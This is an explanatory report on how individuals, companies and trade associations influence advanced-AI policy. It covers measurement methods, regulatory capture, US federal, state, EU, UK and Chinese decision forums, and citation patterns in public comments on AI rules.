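# How far individuals and companies can influence national policy on advanced AI

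## What counts as leverage over national AI policy, and how is it measured?

Advanced AI, often called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that developers build on them. National governments shape its development through statutes, the detailed rules that agencies write under those statutes, enforcement, and what they fund and buy. The European Union belongs alongside national governments in any comparison because its laws bind companies in every member state. Very few people have a formal say in these decisions, so anyone else who wants a different result has to influence those who do.

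Those outsiders include individuals, companies and business associations. An individual acts in her own name, whether she is a member of the public or a researcher at an AI laboratory. A business association, also called a trade association, represents many companies before government. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) separates the three when it sorts public comments on US AI policy by who submitted them. The distinction matters because the three can disagree even when they are connected. An engineer may ask a ministry for a strict rule while her employer lobbies for a loose one and pays dues to an association that wants no rule at all.

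### Being heard and changing the result

Leverage is the ability to make a policy outcome different from what it would otherwise have been. This definition follows the political theorist Brian Barry. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out his account of power and then criticises what others built on it. Barry splits an actor's chance of getting what it wants into two parts. Luck is the chance of getting it without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that chance. If a company has a 60% chance of a lenient rule when it stays silent and a 70% chance when it lobbies, its luck is 60% and its decisiveness is ten percentage points. Someone who sees only that the company got the lenient rule can't tell whether lobbying made the difference. For Barry, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. So if Mexico's interests happen to coincide with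 those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

Access is weaker than leverage, because an outsider has access when decision-makers hear it, whatever they then decide. *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) distinguishes access from involvement, which is contact that the outsider chooses to make. Anyone can answer an open consultation, a government's formal invitation to comment on a question or a draft rule, but an official has to grant a seat on a closed advisory committee. Officials tend to grant such access in exchange for something they need, such as expertise or evidence of public support. Halpin and Fraussen observe that researchers often use access as a stand-in for influence. Access is easy to measure because meetings leave records that anyone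 can count, but an official may hold a meeting to collect facts or, with the decision already made, to be able to say later that industry had its chance to speak.

### Where an outsider can make a difference

Companies can have leverage over the decision to make a law or rule and over its first draft, as well as over later changes to the text, such as an exemption they ask for. The earlier influence is easy to miss. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, imagines a researcher who watches a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups had no effect. The groups may have had nothing left to ask for because they had already shaped the proposal before the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved it.

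Keeping a subject off the agenda leaves even fewer traces, because there is no draft to compare. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called this "nondecision-making". People limit government decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values or its political procedures. A study that starts from a list of decisions will miss it.

Outsiders can also influence how rules are applied after they are written. A duty to inspect has little effect if the agency has no inspectors or interprets its own powers narrowly. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that much of the plausible industry influence of recent decades has taken this form, through weak application of existing rules and jurisdictional boundaries that keep aggressive agencies out. An interest group can also help a sympathetic candidate win office, and may then never need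 to persuade that person.

A company has structural power when the government depends on what the company makes, knows or invests. The company doesn't have to request anything to have this power. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) gives the usual reasoning, which is that private firms make most of the major investment decisions in a capitalist economy, so officials have a reason to accommodate business.

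Scholars disagree about whether groups have power when the way a society works gives them what they want without their having to act. The political scientist Keith Dowding calls this "systematic luck" rather than power. Lukes and Haglund reply that firms constrain politicians simply by carrying on their ordinary business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how firms behave. They argue that a match between interests and outcomes that recurs year after year cannot plausibly be chance. They also point to Scandinavia as evidence that political choices determine how much power business has.

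Dowding's writing offers a useful way, at least in principle, to distinguish powerful groups from those that are only lucky, since only a powerful group can respond when somebody challenges its interests. Nobody can run this test until such a challenge comes.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Political scientists mostly estimate influence by comparing what people or groups asked for with what they got, tracing a decision step by step, or asking the people involved whom they considered influential.

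The comparison of requests with results goes by the name of preference attainment. Its great attraction is that it can pick up influence through almost any channel, secret meetings and structural power included, because influence of whatever kind should appear in the outcome. It also works across large numbers of decisions. A careful version needs a baseline, however. Dür and colleagues place each actor's ideal policy and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, and then add the reversion point, which is where policy would stand if no new law passed. They score success as follows:

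success = |ideal − reversion point| − |ideal − outcome|

A positive score means that the decision brought policy closer to what the actor wanted. In one illustration, actor A wants policy at 20, actor B wants it at 50, and the outcome is 35. Without a new law, policy would have stood at 20. The decision therefore moved policy from A's ideal to 15 points away, and A scores −15. B started 30 points away and finished 15 away, and scores +15. Comparing only the outcome with each actor's ideal would rate them equal, because both end up 15 points away.

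Dür and colleagues call this success rather than influence, since an actor may simply have been lucky. They add that luck alone would not produce a statistical link between success and the type of actor. But if Dowding is right that some groups are lucky because of their position, luck would produce such a link.

Preference attainment also has practical problems. An actor's stated goal may be a bargaining position. The score does not show which channel produced the result, and other explanations for a match are hard to rule out. One lobbyist's success also depends on what opposing lobbyists do, as Egerod and Junk stress, so the same effort can earn quite different scores. On balance, Dür expects the method to overestimate influence. A narrower variant looks for borrowed wording. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to compare US public comments with draft and final rules, and classified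 13.8% of 1,000 sampled cases as direct uptake of a commenter's phrasing. Borrowed wording is firmer evidence of influence than a shared preference, though an agency can adopt a commenter's phrase without moving the policy in that commenter's direction.

Process-tracing follows a decision step by step. The researcher establishes what a group wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how officials responded and how much of what it wanted appeared in the result. Maria Green Cowles used the method to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists helped to bring about the Single European Act, a treaty reform of the 1980s. She based this on the group's access to key decision-makers, how its ideas reappeared in their decisions, and the timing. Done well, process-tracing is the only one of the three methods that shows how influence worked, and it lets the researcher test rival explanations one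 at a time.

Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, unlike preference attainment, which tends to overestimate it. If the crucial conversation took place in private, the chain of evidence has a gap, and a strict researcher may conclude that there was no influence. Interviews fill such gaps badly, because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to deny that anyone swayed them.

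Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that avoided a European compensation fund for oil pollution, which it had vehemently opposed, and moved decisions to the international level, as it wanted. The study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thinks a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, which seems right if its own efforts were the cause. Tracing is also slow, so researchers do it for a few cases, and they tend to pick contentious ones.

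Surveys are much quicker. Researchers ask groups to rate their own or each other's influence, or ask expert observers, and the answers can in principle cover every channel at once. But surveys record a group's reputation for influence. In European trade policy, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that they are weak and the other side is influential. Experts may repeat common beliefs or the findings of earlier studies. Officials are not neutral judges either. *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, which covers 103 groups and 28 EU legislative proposals, links a group's perceived influence partly to whether officials regard it as an insider.

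Findings about political influence can depend on how it is measured. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes two major US studies that used different measures and reached different conclusions. Dür recommends combining methods, so that one that tends to overestimate influence offsets another that tends to underestimate it. That is sensible, but he offers no general rule for what to conclude when the methods disagree.

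### A company with ten requests

A company's success rate can overstate its influence on a law. Suppose a company sends the government ten requests about a draft law and the final law grants seven, which a newspaper could fairly report as a 70% success rate. Three of those seven asked only that the existing law stay as it was, and two had the support of nearly everyone who took part, including the company's usual opponents. Only the other two could be evidence of the company's influence.

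The three defensive wins are weak evidence of leverage, because a company that opposes a policy change will often get the outcome it wants even without lobbying. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a study of 98 issues in Washington by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and describes a tremendous bias in favour of the status quo.

How much to discount such wins depends on the setting. Dür and colleagues note that most Commission proposals in the EU eventually lead to legislation, so a firm that preserves the old rule after the Commission has proposed a new one has achieved something less common. The three wins in the example may well include some real influence, but a count of requests cannot show it. The government had ample reason to grant the two popular requests whether or not this company wrote in.

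So at most two of the ten can show the company's influence, and even those may have another cause. Officials might have planned both changes before the company's letter arrived. A larger firm may have asked for the same thing, or an accident may have changed public opinion. The company may also have heard what was coming and requested it, which takes little effort and lets its lobbyists claim a victory. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to trace the decision by finding out when officials first wrote the two provisions, who else had asked for them, and what the officials would have done otherwise.

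The count can also understate the company's influence. If its opponents wanted a much harsher law and its lobbying stopped them, some of its three refused requests would count as failures even though the company had prevented a worse result. One of the two remaining wins might be the clause on which its whole business depends, and "two out of ten" would then badly understate what it gained. The success rate also depends on how the requests are divided. Had the company split one request into four, the rate would have changed while the law stayed the same.

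### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence. Carpenter and Moss define it as the process or result by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, whether in how rules are written or how they are applied. They distinguish two degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public gets less from a regulation than it should but is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Firms may capture a regulator to keep competitors out, which was the main concern in the early literature, or to weaken rules and reduce enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

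Many writers use the word "leverage" more loosely. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against new laws for particular technologies, relying on the economist George Stigler's 1971 claim that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Stigler told researchers to infer a rule's purpose from who gains by it. But as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some.

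Daniel Carpenter argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that a match between a rule and an industry's wishes does not prove capture. The match could also arise because officials were representing people whose interests the industry shares, because they gave reasonable weight to some feature of the firms, or because the public and the industry wanted the same thing on that point. Carpenter says most earlier research failed to rule out these alternatives. Tran and colleagues repeat the caution in their work on AI rules.

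Under the test that Carpenter and Moss propose for capture, a researcher must first define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be shown to be wrong. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately pursued this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that an industry is satisfied with a policy is therefore not enough to establish capture.

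It is hard to prove that an industry has captured its regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. He wrote that the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Generations of scholars have cited his letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records one interested observer's prediction and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

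The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. On the website ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one workable benchmark: the intent of statutes that the legislature has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have pulled policy away from that intent. The benchmark is of little use where no statute yet covers the subject, as is common with new technology. A researcher would then need another defensible account of what the public stood to gain.

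Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, but they prefer that risk to the current habit of seeing capture everywhere. Their standard also requires intent, so it excludes much structural power. For example, a government might soften a rule because it fears that firms will invest elsewhere, even though no firm has encouraged that fear. The firms' position would have changed the outcome, but this would not count as capture.

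## Where are decisions about advanced AI made?

In the United States, the president, Congress, federal agencies, state governments and the courts each control part of the policy on advanced AI, and some are much easier for an outsider to reach than others. The executive branch made most federal AI policy decisions in 2025 and 2026. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by late November 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, drawing on the New York Times.

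### The president and White House staff

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can issue one without a vote, and the next president can revoke it just as quickly. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. He then told his staff to write an AI action plan, which the White House published that July. A December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The administration added another order in June 2026, a framework in August and an accord in September.

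A president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose a duty on a private company. Existing statutes provide a fair amount of that authority. Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and a later president could try the same. Trump is unlikely to, since he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

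Outsiders mostly reach the White House by invitation or through people they know there. Its staff asked for public comments on the action plan and received more than 10,000, but no law required them to ask. Even senior politicians can be outsiders. When Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats wanted to influence what he did about chip exports. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, and two colleagues held a news conference on the issue, much as an advocacy group would have done.

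### Congress in December 2026

Congress has the widest powers of any US forum. It could require developers to submit models for testing, decide when developers are liable for harm, or ban certain kinds of training. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance specialist who spoke to Newsweek for *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), doubts that the government has a clear legal mechanism to impose an industry-wide pause. Congress could create one by passing a new law. So far it has made little use of its powers over AI. Its best-known AI law of 2025, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

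Congress has many AI bills before it, but getting them to a vote has been difficult. None of the eleven that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on a joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

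Other proposals are still outlines or drafts. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Office of AI Security inside the Commerce Department. In October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

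Chip exports are the exception to this slow progress. Three bills would restrict foreign sales of AI chips and the machines that make them, and their sponsors attached them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that House and Senate leaders had agreed to this and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. By 8 December the House text contained all three bills and looked likely to pass within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which also relays Bloomberg.

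Scott's approval mattered because his committee has jurisdiction over export controls in the Senate, and a committee's chair largely decides whether a bill on its subject gets a hearing or a vote. Jurisdiction over chips is fairly settled, but advanced AI in general touches commerce, the courts, defence, science and homeland security, so several committees claim it. Faisal seems to overstate the effect of these turf fights in blaming them, more than disagreement about policy, for the lack of a general AI law. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found that lawmakers agreed on little about what to do, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also cites Trump's opposition to regulation. Still, the fragmentation helps any company that wants no law, because one reluctant chair may be enough to stop a bill that needs the support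 of several.

Several senators therefore want a new committee. Ruben Gallego filed a resolution in September to create a Senate select committee that could subpoena AI executives, their communications and their companies' finances. It would also study AI's effects on workers, children, elections and energy, according to his office. Ben Ray Luján made a similar call that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and John Hickenlooper followed in November. Elissa Slotkin prefers a joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. The atomic energy committee could send bills to the floor of both chambers, a power that select and joint committees often lack. If Congress copied it faithfully, existing committee chairs would lose jurisdiction, so they have strong reason to resist. Three House members are also launching an AI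 Safety and Innovation Caucus, which could build agreement among members but could not advance bills.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Every bill the outgoing Congress has not passed expires then, so an outsider who got a clause into one of the summer's bills will have to get it into a new one. Trahan plans legislation to require independent experts to evaluate leading models. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, also wants mandatory independent evaluation, along with a joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator Hickenlooper wants the new leader to have a plan ready on the first day. In a letter to both candidates, he suggests that the Senate consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously develop more capable AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

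Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, at least four short of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. For ordinary AI legislation, lobbyists therefore probably gain more by focusing on Republicans who might cross over than on committed Democrats. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could also put AI rules into must-pass bills, as the chip bills' sponsors have done, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

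Control of committees also gives a party immediate power to demand information from companies. In October, House Democrats, then in the minority, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had acted in ways its designers did not intend. The companies could decline, but from January the same members, as committee chairs, can demand documents and testimony under oath.

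Anyone may write to a member of Congress, but testifying requires an invitation, and members can do much of their work in private. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) recalls that Schumer organised off-the-record AI meetings for senators in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg, of the advocacy group CAIDP, objected in writing at the time. Hickok had already taken part in the House's deliberations that year by testifying at a public hearing in March.

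### Agencies: chip licences and model tests

The most consequential federal agency for advanced AI so far has been the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. It decides who abroad can get the chips needed to train advanced models, but it has no authority over how American companies train models in the United States.

BIS has changed its export policy several times. In January 2025, at the end of Biden's term, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, under Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments. The change of president could explain that reversal about as well as the protests. In January 2026, BIS replaced a presumption of denial with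 case-by-case review for certain chip exports to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One condition is that a seller may ship no more of a chip to China and Macau than half the volume it ships to US customers for use in the United States.

A November 2026 rule tightened export controls again. The controls had applied to the chips themselves, and Chinese companies could avoid them by renting computing power in another country. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance.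 That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for frontier training. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some US-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

The timetable gave outsiders very little time to influence the rule. BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and it became law on 19 November. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve the affected customers have until 17 February, 90 days after the start date, to obtain a licence. To spare them the application, BIS would have to change the rule within about a month of comments closing.

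BIS may not have been the right office to persuade. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and security staff. A chip company with excellent contacts at Commerce could have spent the autumn talking to people who were not writing the rule. Morrison Foerster advises affected firms to consider raising concerns directly, through trade associations or in public comments. Direct contact and trade associations may matter more, because firms can use them before the next rule is drafted.

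Commerce also houses the government's main centre for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, compares US models with foreign ones, and works on voluntary standards. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to establish the institute in statute (*Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*), but the bill never became law. The Trump administration was therefore able to rename and redirect the institute in June 2025 without asking Congress.

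Without a federal statute on frontier models, CAISI has had to rely on voluntary agreements with American developers to test their models. Its findings can still matter a good deal, since a government warning could alarm customers, and other agencies may act on what CAISI learns. But CAISI's role is advisory, so if an outsider persuades it that a model is dangerous, someone else would still have to act on its advice.

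### The states and the courts

State governments can regulate companies that operate or sell within their borders, unless federal law displaces theirs. California and New York both passed laws on frontier developers in 2025. State attorneys general also have leverage because they enforce older consumer protection and charity laws. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. They allowed it in October 2025 on conditions unlike any a federal official had obtained by law, including that a safety committee of the charity's board keep the authority to halt the release of a model.

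Courts decide only the disputes that people bring to them. Three authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its models. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training on purchased books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Two days after the ruling, another judge in the same district rejected part of its reasoning in a case against Meta. One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, so a question may stay open until an appeals court rules.

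A court could also block an executive order or strike down an agency rule, so litigation can affect decisions made in the other forums. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An author whose book a company copied easily meets this test, while a researcher who fears that next year's models will be uncontrollable probably does not.

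### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union has already passed the kind of law that Congress is debating. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt them. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other uses of AI. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

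Much of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025, with comments from close to a thousand participants. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the underlying duties apply whether or not a company signs. European law can also be scaled back after it passes, and each such revision gives outsiders another chance to influence it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, a change that needed the agreement of both Parliament and Council.

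In the United Kingdom, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants, so ministers make the decisive choices before they introduce a bill. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but did not introduce such a bill in 2025. Instead, it relies on the AI Security Institute, which, like CAISI, tests models with the developers' agreement. Ministers do not have to consult on every policy, but when they do, the courts expect them to consult while the decision is still open and to consider the responses conscientiously. A judge can quash a decision that fails this standard.

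China's central leadership sets the direction, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, writes most of the specific rules together with other ministries. The regulator requires companies to register many public AI services before launch, which gives it a say over their release that no US agency had in 2025. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The regulator usually publishes drafts for comment, and companies and academics respond. But Chinese courts cannot strike down a national regulation, and openly campaigning against the leadership's policy is dangerous. Outside experts have a chance to influence policy if they accept the leadership's goal and limit their arguments to how to achieve it.

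### What companies still decide alone

Without a federal statute, American developers generally decide whether to train a larger model, how long to test it and whether to release it. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing a model whose weights anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests, and then released it in August. No official had to approve either step. European law and the new state laws impose duties on companies making such decisions, but mostly leave the decisions to them.

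Competition limits that freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he would be open to a verifiable pause in advanced AI development if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely. A single company can stop whenever it likes, but Amodei's condition reflects a worry that rivals would carry on, and only governments can remove that worry. The leading companies therefore make some decisions themselves and petition governments for others. Outsiders can try to influence these companies as employees, investors, large customers or critics, but a company owes most of them no explanation.

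### Who has to consult, and who has to answer

| Forum | Who decides | How an outsider can enter | Must the decider answer? | How fast it moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | President and senior staff | Invitation, personal contact, occasional requests for comment | No | Days to months |
| Congress | Committee chairs and party leaders, then both chambers and the president | Letters, meetings, testimony by invitation | No | Often years; weeks inside a must-pass bill |
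| Federal agency, ordinary rule | Agency head, usually after White House review | Written comments, open to anyone; meetings | Yes, to significant comments | Often a year or more |
| Federal agency, export rule | BIS, with other departments and White House staff | Meetings; comments, sometimes after the rule takes effect | No | Days from publication of the text |
| CAISI | Commerce officials, with the developer's consent to testing | Testing agreements, technical work, occasional requests for comment | No | Weeks to months |
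| US states | Legislature and governor; attorney general | Hearings, meetings, complaints, ballot measures in some states | Rarely | Often one legislative session |
| US courts | Judges and sometimes juries | A lawsuit by an injured party; supporting briefs | Yes, to the parties | Weeks for an emergency order, years for a final ruling |
| European Union | Commission, Parliament and Council; AI Office for enforcement | Consultations, meetings, expert groups, members of Parliament | Only in some cases, such as a valid citizens' initiative with a million signatures | Years for a law |
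| United Kingdom | Ministers, then Parliament | Consultations, meetings, members of Parliament, petitions | Ministers must consider replies once they consult | Months to years |
| China | Party leadership, State Council and ministries | Comments on drafts, expert advice, company contacts | No | Months for a regulation |
| AI company | Executives and board | Employment, investment, large contracts, publicity | Rarely | Days to months |

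Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Courts have also required agencies to respond to significant comments, and can overturn a rule if the agency doesn't. A private citizen with a good objection can therefore force an agency to address it in writing, more easily than through any other channel into the US executive branch.

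The duty does not apply to executive orders, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Act. It also does not cover voluntary agreements between the government and a company, because these bind only those who sign them. Export controls are exempt even though agencies make them through rulemaking. BIS (2025) and BIS (2026) both state that the Export Control Reform Act lets the bureau impose such changes without prior notice and comment. The same section also removes the usual ground for challenging an agency's decision in court. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule, although the law did not require it to.

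Federal policy on advanced AI has therefore developed mainly through measures that don't require public consultation. Officials have good reasons for choosing them, since advance notice of a chip restriction, for instance, would give buyers months to stockpile. But the choice of measure also determines who gets heard. A company that negotiates a voluntary agreement sees the draft and can refuse to sign, while the public may first learn of the terms when the parties announce them. The choice also limits research, because a study like *DOCKET* has no texts to compare when the only exchange was a conversation with White House staff.

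When officials can make a decision quickly, they can also undo it quickly. An agency that wants to repeal an ordinary rule must normally consult again, which protects whoever benefited from the rule. A concession in an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to. If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act and gives the new office power to write binding rules, those rules would fall under the 1946 Act unless Congress adds an exemption like the one it gave to export controls. Such an exemption would be easy to overlook in a long bill, and it would leave people without contacts in Washington with no right to be heard on the new rules.

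## What does answering a government consultation achieve?

Answering a consultation takes no money, contacts or invitation, so it is the easiest channel for an outsider to use. Most comments change nothing. How much a comment can achieve depends partly on what the government has published. If it has proposed a binding rule, officials often have to answer serious objections, which they usually don't have to do if they have only asked questions.

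### From a proposed rule to a final one

US federal agencies make ordinary binding rules through notice-and-comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency first needs a statute that gives it power over the subject. Its staff draft the rule, often after talking to the companies it would affect, and White House officials review the draft if the rule is major. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments, mostly through Regulations.gov. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but 30 to 60 days is common. After the comment period, the agency publishes the final rule, revised or unchanged, with an explanation. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and people it harms can challenge it in court.

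The agency must respond only to significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right. It does not have to agree with the comments or count how many took each side. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated this duty to respond as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court instead described it as a procedural requirement of the 1946 Act. Courts can enforce the duty on either view, and organised groups write with that in mind. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on such groups sending enormous comments that seemed designed for "packing the record" before a lawsuit.

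By the time an agency asks for comments, it has usually made its main choices. Courts also require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers of the proposal could have anticipated it. If a comment persuades the agency to do something quite different, the agency may have to start again with a new proposal, which gives it a reason to prefer small changes. Organised groups partly avoid this problem because, as Holm and Goodwin note, they also have influence before the formal comment stage.

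A request for information comes earlier than a proposed rule and binds the agency less. The agency publishes questions instead of a draft, and may follow up with a report, guidance, a proposed rule or nothing. Unless it makes a rule, it has no duty to respond to what people send. The White House used a request for information to gather views on its 2025 AI action plan. Officials may be more open to persuasion at this stage, but commenters can't force them to explain why they rejected an idea.

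### Britain, Australia and China

Few developed countries ask the general public to comment on complete draft regulations, as the United States does. Many focus on particular stakeholders instead, according to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*. British ministers typically consult on a set of policy options before introducing a bill. Once Parliament has passed the bill, courts cannot strike it down for poor consultation. Government guidance asks departments to publish a response within twelve weeks or explain the delay.

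Australian departments often start with a discussion paper, which may be even further from a legal text. Under Australian law, officials should consult before making detailed rules under a statute, but a rule made without consultation is still valid.

Chinese procedure looks more like the American kind, since ministries usually publish the full text of a draft and normally allow at least 30 days for comments. But they don't have to publish the comments or answer them. To judge whether a comment changed anything, an outsider can only compare the draft with the final version and guess why they differ.

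### Who supplies evidence on AI rules

Tran and colleagues collected the comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept only dockets that led to some government response, such as a report or guidance, so their sample excludes requests that officials dropped. Most of the 13,698 comments were probably on the action plan, which drew more than 10,000.

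The researchers then removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, because earlier work had found that such comments rarely contain much substance. This removed about 76% of the collection, and at least 8,327 of the removed comments came from individuals. Nearly all the other short comments were form comments, with a median length of 113 words. Further filters removed files without readable text, supplementary attachments and near-identical comments from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. The results therefore describe people and organisations that write at length, and they can't show whether any of the short comments made a good point.

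The researchers extracted about 26,500 citations from the remaining comments. Just over half were to websites, a fifth to research articles, a slightly smaller share to government documents, and 6% to laws and court cases. The table compares each type of commenter with a company that wrote a comment of the same length, so a figure of 2 means twice as many citations as the company.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
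|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |

*Not a statistically significant difference from companies.

Companies cited less than every other kind of organisation and relied mostly on websites. The associations that represent them cited law far more often, which Tran and colleagues read as a possible division of labour.

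Companies did not cite their own work more than others did, although the researchers had expected them to because an earlier study of the food industry had found this. Self-citation was common in every type of organisation, but 38 commenters, or 5% of those examined, accounted for 55% of it. Thirteen of these were civil society organisations, ten were companies, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When companies cited their own research, 64% of the papers had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities, though the company figure is based on only 117 citations.

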